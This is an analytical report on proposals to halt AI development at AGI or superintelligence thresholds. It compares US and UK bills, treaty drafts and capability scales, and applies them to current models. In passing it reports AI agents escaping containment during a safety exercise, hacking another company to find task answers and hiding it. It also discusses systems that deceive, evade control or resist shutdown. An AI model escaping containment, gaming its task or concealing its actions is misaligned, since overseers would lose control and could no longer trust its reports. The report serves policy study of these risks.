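# General intelligence and superintelligence thresholds as triggers for halting AI development

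## What a general capability trigger is and what it must do

A general capability trigger is a condition on an AI system's overall ability that, once met, obliges the parties to an agreement, or the people subject to a law, to halt development. The halt is a binding stop to training or developing AI beyond a stated point, and may be temporary (a pause) or open-ended (a prohibition). Depending on the threshold the drafters choose, the condition is met when the system's general ability matches or exceeds that of people. Nobody has to show that the system can do any particular harmful thing.

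Such proposals rely mainly on two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though writers disagree about which people and which tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Others refer to human-level reasoning and don't mention economic value.

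Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a higher threshold. The usual starting point is a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Greatly" rules out a system only slightly better than people. "Virtually all", as IEEE's *hyper intelligence* explains, rules out systems that beat people at a bounded set of tasks, so a chess program does not count however well it plays. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify which humans the system has to beat. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets the bar at surpassing the sum of human intelligence, which a system could fail to do even if it outperformed every living physicist, lawyer and general individually.

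Lawmakers in the US and UK have now made proposals of this kind. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US, a year after Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. On September 8, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK. More than 70 MPs and peers support it, but the government does not, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Neither bill is likely to become law soon, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave the American one little chance. But the House of Commons scheduled its first chamber debate on regulating advanced AI for November 19 (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced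 AI*), and Casar wants a narrower bill in the next Congress.

### Definitions, compute limits and hazards

A definition is only one part of a trigger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) splits the design of an AI rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, which value of the metric is the threshold, and which requirements apply above it. Bostrom's sentence roughly answers only the question of which models. Turning it into a trigger would require choosing a set of tests, a group of people whose scores the system must beat, a pass mark, and a body to run the tests and announce the result. It would also require specifying what everyone must stop doing once a system passes.

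A compute limit is a threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is attractive because developers can calculate the figure before training starts, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends it only as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. A cap on training compute also wouldn't pause progress by itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models below the cap.

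A hazard-specific trigger is a condition on one dangerous ability, such as help with making biological weapons. AI companies have written such thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, ties particular capabilities to particular safety measures. Koessler and colleagues describe how a regulator or company could derive a threshold by deciding how much risk to tolerate, modeling the pathways from an ability to actual harm, and setting the threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk passes the limit. A general trigger is set without modeling these pathways. Its defenders think this is an advantage because they doubt that anyone can model the relevant pathways in time.

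### The case for a general line

The main argument is about control. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that he described a system able to improve itself, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. The reasoning is roughly that people control a system by noticing what it does, working out why, and stopping it if they must. Once the system has aims that its overseers do not share, each of these steps depends on whether they are more capable than the system. A system that is better than its overseers at planning, persuasion, programming and deception might defeat them at every step, even though none of these skills looked alarming when tested alone. If that is right, a list of separate dangerous abilities is the wrong tool, because the danger comes from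 their combination.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "could win" to "would try", because a very able system whose aims suit its overseers need not escape anyone's control. There is also evidence that control can fail well before superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. The incident, which became public in July 2026, makes the worry about control much harder to dismiss. It gives less support to drawing the line at superintelligence, since those agents escaped without meeting Bostrom's definition.

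A list of hazards also goes out of date, because a hazard-specific trigger works only for hazards that somebody has thought of. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about technologies: an agreement that prohibited only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop methods it doesn't cover. The point plausibly applies to hazards too, because a more capable system may do things that its evaluators never thought to test. A measure of overall ability would at least rise when the system improved, but this helps only if the unforeseen hazard comes with general ability. A narrow system trained on genetic data could be very dangerous and still score close to zero on other tasks.

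A general trigger is also easier to explain to voters. In a post quoted by Axios, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". Most people can follow that, but few would read a table of laboratory-assistance scores. According to *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), some 68,000 people had by late 2025 signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for prohibiting its development until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. This is weak evidence for general triggers over specific ones, because the statement did not offer signatories a hazard-by-hazard alternative and people can sign a statement that isn't testable.

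### The case against

Critics first object that the thresholds are vague. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that the UK government, answering a question in the House of Lords in January 2026, said people still debate both how to define superintelligence and whether it can be achieved. AGI is no better defined. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

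To see how much these choices matter, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The test used five families of definition and one position that rejects yes-or-no verdicts. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, human psychological testing, or the efficiency of learning new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labor. Because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, the disagreement among definitions matters more than the exact tally.

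A survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite shows how much the wording of a milestone can affect forecasts of when it will be reached. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 and labor to be fully automated by 2116. These forecasts are already out of date, but they put two similar-sounding milestones 69 years apart, in part because automation also requires employers to adopt the machines.

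Vagueness alone need not make a trigger unworkable. Laws often draw sharp lines through vague distinctions, as with the age of majority, and treaty parties can agree on a definition of AGI without settling what intelligence is. But rival states will care a good deal about who chooses that definition. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever fixes the working definition also fixes when anyone can say AGI has arrived, which can move company valuations and start or delay regulation.

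A general capability trigger also stops work that nobody fears. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is open to a temporary pause and wants an AI agency, but he opposes the US bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) argues that a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would guarantee that the US falls behind. He prefers language from Anthony Aguirre that would allow narrow tools to continue. Under that language, developers could build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they can align and control them. This keeps a general criterion but replaces the ban with a burden of proof. The UK government, by contrast, will not back Sobel's bill but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks,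 according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

The lack of an agreed way to measure general capability looks like the more serious problem. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too near the top for the test to separate them. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores. *Training Compute Thresholds* adds that the cruder a metric is as a proxy for risk, the less burdensome and less final the requirements attached to it should be. This principle weighs against general triggers in particular, because a halt is about as burdensome as a requirement can be and overall ability is not obviously a good proxy for danger. Defenders can reply that the principle assumes mistakes can be corrected later,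 which might not be possible after a loss of control.

### Six tests for a trigger

A workable trigger must pass the six tests below. They adapt the features that *Training Compute Thresholds* lists for a good regulatory metric and Finke's conditions for relaxing a treaty's limits. Most of Finke's conditions apply equally to imposing limits.

1. Clear wording. Lawyers from two countries, given the same facts about a system, should reach the same verdict.
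2. Measurability. Somebody must be able to run a procedure at tolerable cost and come out with a number, or at least a plain yes or no.
3. Warning before the danger point. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, but they can test abilities only on a system that already exists, so the line has to sit some way below the level that people fear. How far below depends on speed. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes.
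4. Resistance to manipulation. A developer might adjust a model's score on a known test without much changing what the model can do. Pressure can come from the other side too: Finke expects some actors to work at keeping limits in place after the danger has passed, and a state that is behind might like to see its rival's system cross the line.
5. Checkability by a distrustful rival. Compute does fairly well here, because the firms that rent out computing power can count its use without seeing the model. Tests of ability may need access to details that a company, or an army, wants to keep secret.
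6. A fair balance of false alarms and misses.

Meeting one test tends to make another harder to meet. Finke observes that easily verified conditions generally track the real risk less accurately. A committee of experts asked to judge "overall ability" would track it more accurately, but its judgment would be harder to verify.

The balance of errors needs a little more explanation. A trigger can go wrong in two ways:

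| | System is dangerous | System is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger met | Correct halt | False alarm: harmless work stops |
| Trigger not met | Miss: dangerous work goes on | Correct permission to continue |

Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms. Suppose a false alarm does harm F, a miss does harm M, and the chance that a given system is dangerous is p. The average harm is (1 − p)F from halting and pM from continuing, so halting is better whenever p exceeds F/(F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% chance of danger is enough. Two governments that agree about p could still want different triggers. One that expects a miss to end in catastrophe will want the trigger set very low. One that expects AI to transform medicine, or fears that a country outside the agreement will use the halt to overtake it, will put F much higher and so want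 a higher trigger.

Other industries have set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues note that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for that kind of rule, so whoever sets a general trigger is partly guessing at the probability.

People may not even agree on which cell of the table a case belongs in. The sponsors of the US bill said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, which is one of the traits they propose to ban, and Reason concluded that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already developed. Reason would see a halt under the bill as a false alarm, while the sponsors, who believe that the companies are already losing control of their models, would see it as correct but late.

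## How proposed treaties and bills word the superintelligence they would ban

Reason and the sponsors of the US bill broadly agree about what today's models can do. Whether the bill would cover those models depends on a few words in it, and the result would differ under other texts that have the same aim but different wording. The term "superintelligence" doesn't settle the question by itself, since President Trump now wants to use it for AI in general, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

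Drafters have worded the threshold in four ways. They compare a system with a named model, compare it with people, ask whether it could overpower people, or restrict precursors, which are abilities that could lead to superintelligence. Some texts use more than one approach.

### Comparison with a named model

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model, available to anyone who paid for ChatGPT. Because the letter used an existing product as the benchmark, nobody had to define intelligence or pick a group of people to test.

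The letter didn't define "powerful", though. A new model might write better programs than GPT-4 but worse French, and two labs could honestly disagree about whether it counted. They couldn't settle the matter by comparing inputs either, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or how much computation went into it. Because GPT-4 is a fixed reference point and leading models passed it long ago, a ban in those words would now cover the whole frontier. The labs did not pause, and the later texts discussed here use other measures.

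### Comparison with human performance

The same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence ban*. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is the strictest comparison with people in these texts. It excludes a system if any specialists still match it on a sizable group of tasks. The word "significantly" also excludes a system that outperforms everyone only slightly.

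The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal in 2025, sets a much lower threshold. It defines superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all three of these traits: it can work on its own for long stretches in open-ended settings, it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks", and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that get around human control. The word "match" means the performance trait includes systems that are only as good as people, which most writers would call AGI. CongressDocket, a website that summarizes bills, loses this meaning by describing the trait as "superhuman".

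S. 2938 defines superintelligence but would not ban it. The bill would set up a federal program to test advanced models, which it identifies by a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and to help Congress judge whether such systems could reach superintelligence. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the program would also draw up options for preventing that, including nationalization, and the Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent framework. A broad definition of superintelligence does little harm in a bill like this, because a system that meets it would prompt more study. If the same definition triggered a halt, it would stop work on human-level AI.

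Sanders and Casar use very similar language and attach a permanent ban to it, but their announcement and its accompanying summary set different thresholds. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, released by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on September 3, 2026, described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the short summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", along with any that "can easily be modified" to do so. A system that only equals people in many areas would meet the summary's definition but not the announcement's.

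S. 5493, the bill they introduced on September 23, is narrower in one respect. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first half of its definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in "most" domains or tasks, rather than "a broad range". A system could equal people at translation, programming, chess and legal exams, which many readers would accept as a broad range, and still fall behind them in more than half of whichever areas were counted. The bill may also have dropped "match", since *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes the system as exceeding human ability. But news paraphrases are weak evidence of the exact verb in a bill, as CongressDocket's use of "superhuman" shows.

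None of these three versions specifies which humans are the benchmark. "Human cognitive performance" might be that of a typical adult, a trained professional or the best person alive, and a system could meet the definition under the first reading years before it did under the last.

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, reads the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes barring developers from building systems that are high in all three. Aguirre would still allow a program that predicts protein structures, which is highly intelligent in this sense but neither general nor autonomous; a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow; and a chatbot that only answers questions, which is general and able but can't do much without a person. The test therefore appeals to people such as Marcus who want to protect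 useful tools. But the word "high" is a problem because autonomy in particular comes in degrees, and a developer can add a lot of it to a finished model by connecting it to a browser, a bank account and a program that keeps prompting it to continue.

### Power to disempower humanity

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that argues for a halt, defines superintelligence by what it could do to people. Its draft treaty, published in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers AI superhuman enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI expanded on the draft in their proposed international agreement of November 2025.

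This definition describes what its authors fear, and it excludes a superhuman drug designer that couldn't destroy anybody. But no one can test whether a system meets it. A system that fails in a simulation may be hiding its ability, or may only lack a tool that somebody will give it next year, and a system that passed outside the simulation would kill everyone. MIRI's drafters seem to have understood this, because their draft treaty relies little on the definition in practice and presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond its computing limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

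The second half of the definition in S. 5493 closely resembles MIRI's. According to Cappelletti, it covers a system that can plan and execute "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Disempowerment is a lower threshold than destruction, since people could survive and still lose any say over their future. The September 3 summary lowered the threshold further by giving "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example. A system would need extraordinary capabilities to overthrow the government, but it might only need to be good at producing convincing lies at scale to undermine it.

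The British bill defines superintelligence by its threat to national security rather than by comparison with people. Out-Law reports that ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted it for Sobel. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can do serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The range of tasks the system can do does not matter, so the bill might ban a narrow system that could shut down the army's communications, but would allow one that was superhuman at physics, medicine and poetry if it could not overcome those authorities.

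How capable a system must be to meet this threshold depends partly on the verbs. Neutralizing the armed forces would take enormous power, but even burglars can circumvent the police. The condition of serious damage to national security excludes burglary, but it may not exclude a system that could break into a power grid and cover its tracks. The text also joins the four authorities with "and", so a developer's lawyer would argue that a system must be able to defeat all of them. British courts normally read a plural in a statute as including the singular, so a prosecutor who could show that a system had the power to defeat one would probably have the better case.

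Neither national definition would work in a treaty as written. The British bill would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition of superintelligence, but it defines superintelligence by damage to Britain. China has no reason to accept that definition and would presumably want its own security included. A drafter could write "the security of any party" instead, but states build military AI to neutralize enemy forces, so the more effective such a system was, the more clearly it would meet the definition. MIRI's wording, "humanity", avoids this problem but creates a test that nobody can carry out.

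### Lists of precursors

Both 2026 bills also restrict abilities that fall short of superintelligence. S. 5493 defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Under the bill, Reason reports, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Reason identifies two of the traits and Roll Call another three:

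- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- uplift (meaning real assistance) in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably subverting shutdown commands, which Sanders's office gave as an example of a banned ability when it announced the bill.

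Several items on this list are hazard-specific triggers placed inside a general ban. The list would ban a model that could help people make nerve agents but do nothing else, though nobody would call that model superintelligent. Automating AI research, by contrast, bears directly on general ability, because a system that does such research well can help build a more capable successor.

ControlAI's text sets different rules for three classes of precursor, two of which are resources and skills. The Home Secretary would monitor resources, chiefly computing power, through the companies that supply them. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a system's skill at attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, or developing high-risk technology such as weapons. These skills count only if the system can exercise them "independently", which means that any human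 involvement is nominal, consists of carrying out the system's instructions, or is too slight to amount to meaningful control. This limit is sensible because it excludes a security tool that a human expert directs step by step but still covers an agent that chooses its own targets.

Some of the skills are still defined broadly. The money clause covers any system that can independently control revenue-generating activity sufficient to acquire "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". An agent that ran a profitable online shop and paid its own hosting bill would seem to qualify.

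The third class is what the bill calls accelerants. The only one it names is automated AI research and development, which it bans outright. Anyone who intentionally pursues the objective of having AI systems do AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy" commits an offence punishable by up to life imprisonment. The bill's definition of AI research covers activities from forming hypotheses to generating training data and designing specialized chips.

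### The wordings compared

| Text | Human standard | Breadth | Margin | Systems easily modified to qualify | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | None; compares with GPT-4 | Not stated | "More powerful" | Not mentioned | The labs, or governments if they refuse |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | "Essentially all" cognitive tasks | "Significantly outperform" | Not mentioned | Nobody named |
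| MIRI's treaty texts, 2025 | Humanity as an opponent | No list of tasks | Enough to destroy humanity | Computing limits apply whatever the system can do | A body that the parties set up |
| Aguirre's essay, 2025 | Human level, roughly | High generality | High on autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Depends on how one rates autonomy | An independent authority |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | "Human", unspecified | "Most" | "Match or exceed" | Included | Congress, with advice from the Secretary of Energy |
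| Sanders-Casar summary, September 3, 2026 | "Human", unspecified | "A broad range" | "Match or exceed" | Included | A new federal agency |
| S. 5493, as Stan and Reason describe it | "Human", unspecified | "Most" | Exceed | One precursor trait is enough for a ban | A new Department of AI, and the courts |
| ControlAI's text of the UK bill | None; names four British authorities | No list of tasks | Enough to do serious damage to UK security | Home Secretary may act when a precursor skill is "approaching" a risky level | The Home Secretary, and the courts |

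The column on modification can determine whether a company has complied. Suppose a company trains a model that could run for days by itself, then ships it with a setting that stops it after ten minutes. The company has complied with a definition that covers only what a system exhibits. It hasn't complied with one that includes "can easily be modified", because a customer could remove the setting in an afternoon. But that definition also needs to specify what counts as "easily". An afternoon's work does and a month of further training by a large team probably doesn't, but a lot of what makes models more capable falls between those two.

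### Applying the wordings to a current model

According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research. The *Technical primer* published on November 30 by the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, describes AI systems across the industry as proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

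The pause letter's wording covers the model, which is more powerful than GPT-4 on any reasonable reading, but the Statement on Superintelligence does not. If people still choose the research agenda because they do it better, the model does not outperform all humans at one of the most important cognitive tasks in its maker's business. People may instead choose it only because they prefer to stay in charge, which would not be evidence about the model's ability. Even then, nobody has the proof across every field that "all humans" and "essentially all" require.

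By contrast, the Sanders-Casar summary would extend the ban to human-level AI, and arguably to models that have been on sale for some time, because a system need only "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. A model that writes software, explains contracts, translates and solves hard mathematics at least as well as an ordinary adult meets that test, even if it does worse than a child at some picture puzzles. The question would be harder if the comparison were with the best specialists, but the summary does not set that standard.

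Replacing "a broad range" with "most" opens the performance half of the definition to real dispute, because somebody has to list the domains and decide how much each counts. The model probably passes if the list consists of office work done on a computer, but it may not if the list includes running a kitchen, calming a frightened patient and learning a new trade over several years. The Hawley-Blumenthal wording would also require long autonomous operation and the potential for the model to change itself in ways that evade control, so a prosecutor would have more to prove. Limited autonomy is now a weaker defense, since GovAI reports that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. The same evidence moves the model closer to Aguirre's threshold, which chatbots used to fall short of because of their limited autonomy.

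S. 5493 makes that dispute almost irrelevant, because it bans a model that has even one precursor trait, such as automating AI research. A defense lawyer might reply that the model automates only about a quarter of the work and that "automate" means all of it. But the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI has automated research. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks the findings show that Anthropic already has. If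 so, the company would find it hard to persuade a court that its AI does not greatly accelerate research.

No public evidence suggests that the model could destroy humanity, so it falls outside MIRI's definition. It is less clear whether the model meets ControlAI's definition. Sanders's office notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged cases of their AI escaping control and hacking into other companies' systems. These cases are some evidence that a model can circumvent people, but much weaker evidence that it could get past a government or seriously damage a nation's security by doing so. I expect a court would want much stronger evidence.

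The clause on accelerants fits Anthropic's research program much better. It covers research in which the AI system determines or "materially influences" the aims, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Work done with only high-level supervision probably lacks that approval. The company could comply by having an employee sign off on every stage, although sign-off can become a formality when the system works faster than the employee can read. The offence also applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, so a laboratory in San Francisco could continue work that one in London would have to stop.

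### Objections to the wording and the sponsors' replies

Reason mainly objects that S. 5493 bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. This objection is weak by itself, since laws against possessing nerve agents also ban something for the harm it could do. The objection to the bill's wording is stronger, because the phrase "could lead to" sets no probability, and almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence eventually. The bill mentions "recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, once and doesn't define it, though Casar has made banning it a priority. Criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer who wasn't sure whether a model had a listed trait would be taking a serious risk by continuing.

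The ban on possession creates a further difficulty because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained network) and keep it on a home computer. If the trait of deceiving humans is as broad as Roll Call describes, it could cover a model that bluffs well at poker.

The sponsors' general answer to all this is that the bill is partly meant to catch present systems. Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The bill's announcement also quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a halt is outlandish, but it doesn't help a developer work out which models are legal.

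Casar has responded to criticism that the bill is too broad by saying that it would not pause all AI systems and that the technology could bring medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, which applies only to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. But the ban on precursor traits is a separate provision, and according to Reason, it covers any system that displays one. Casar's later proposal for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would drop most of the listed traits, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the present bill does not do.

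When Marcus objected to a permanent, unilateral ban on September 3, only the announcement and the summary were available. The introduced bill partly addresses his concern about scope by changing "a broad range" to "most", but its ban is still permanent and still applies whether or not other countries agree. The sponsors point out that the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. Some in the industry want such an agreement before any mandatory pause. Casar replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the fear that China would take the lead, which no definition could remove.

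Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and shares the sponsors' concern, gave them credit for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

The British government, which will not back Sobel's bill, has pointed to disagreement over how to define superintelligence. That objection is weaker against this text than against the American one, because ControlAI's definition requires no view about intelligence. A minister would have to judge whether a system threatened the state, a kind of judgment home secretaries already make about people and organizations. The text also partly answers the charge of overreach. The Home Secretary would have to lay evidence before Parliament, before prescribing precautions, that they restrict no more than the identified threats require, and review that assessment at least every six months.

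The offences are harder to defend on this ground. Activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill count as facilitating superintelligence, and an improvement is material if an expert evaluator would consider it meaningful. A company that trained an agent to break into its clients' networks, so that the clients could fix the holes, would be improving such a skill. The bill rules out the defence that the work was meant to produce benefits. The company could only argue that its staff kept meaningful control over each attack, or wait for the Home Secretary to take the skill off the list. The bill allows her to add skills but does not expressly allow her to remove them.

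## Choosing the human standard with levels of AGI

Most of these texts compare a system with "human" performance without specifying which humans. Drafters could specify this by adopting an existing scale in which each level requires a system to outperform a larger share of people. A treaty would name one level, and the parties would halt development when a system reached it.

The best-known ladder comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and proposed levels of performance in place of a single finish line:

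| Level | Performance required | General systems | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | People doing piecework through Amazon's Mechanical Turk | Calculator software |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None yet | Siri, Alexa |
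| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None yet | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None yet | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None yet (this would be ASI) | AlphaFold |

"Skilled" means having the skill the task requires, so when the task is writing English, only people who are literate and fluent in English count. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. A general system is rated at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. A halt that applied only to general systems would exempt AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as would Aguirre's proposal.

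*Defining AI Agents* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2026) criticizes this scheme for making generality all or nothing, and proposes five levels instead. A yes-or-no distinction would be convenient for a treaty, but only if the parties could agree on which systems count as narrow. A system that could do everything a large law firm does might be classified as either narrow or general.

The current version of the paper, from September 2025, renames level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but keeps the 2023 examples and doesn't rate any 2026 model. Morris and colleagues rated the early chatbots as Emerging partly because they were weak at mathematics, which is no longer true of leading models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

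### Six principles and a separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues also drew six principles from the definitions they reviewed. A definition of AGI should:

1. judge what a system can do, regardless of how it works or whether it is conscious;
2. require both generality and performance;
3. cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks without requiring a robot body;
4. count potential, so that a system qualifies once it demonstrates the ability, even if nobody has deployed it;
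5. use tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score;
6. describe a path with several levels instead of one endpoint.

Counting potential is essential for a halt, because otherwise a company could finish a dangerous model and avoid the halt by not deploying it. But this somewhat conflicts with the preference for real-life tasks. Morris and colleagues want benchmarks to approximate how a system performs when deployed, and they note that DALL-E 2, an Expert system in theory, may be only Competent in practice because most users can't write good prompts. Somebody choosing software should care about the lower rating, but an inspector deciding on a halt should care about the higher one, since the developer or a later user may know how to get more out of the model.

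Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users choose how much to allow. Keeping the two scales separate prevents a company from avoiding a capability trigger by selling a highly capable model as a mere consultant. A treaty that also counts autonomy, as the Hawley-Blumenthal definition does, needs a threshold on each scale.

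### Other ladders

OpenAI's scale combines ability and autonomy. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), citing Bloomberg, lists five stages: chatbots; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organizations, which can do an organization's work. OpenAI had presented the stages to employees at an all-hands meeting, according to Fortune (2024). Quartz reported that a reasoner should solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools, and that an agent should be able to act for its user for several days. At the time, OpenAI's executives placed the company at the first stage and close to the second.

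These stages don't form a single scale. A system that helped invent drugs by proposing molecules, but never acted on its own, would be an innovator but not an agent. OpenAI also doesn't seem to rely on the stages for public announcements. When its president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, AGI Society noted that he gave no definition, test or threshold.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's newer framework, covers testing in much more detail. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give a system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks for each faculty, then calculate what percentage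 of the people the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in each faculty.

So far, Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. They report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework and launched a public hackathon to help build the missing tests.

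The two DeepMind papers share several authors but use different human standards. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults skilled at the task, while Burnell and colleagues, in the newer paper, use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The 99th percentile is therefore a much lower threshold in the newer paper on any task that takes special training.

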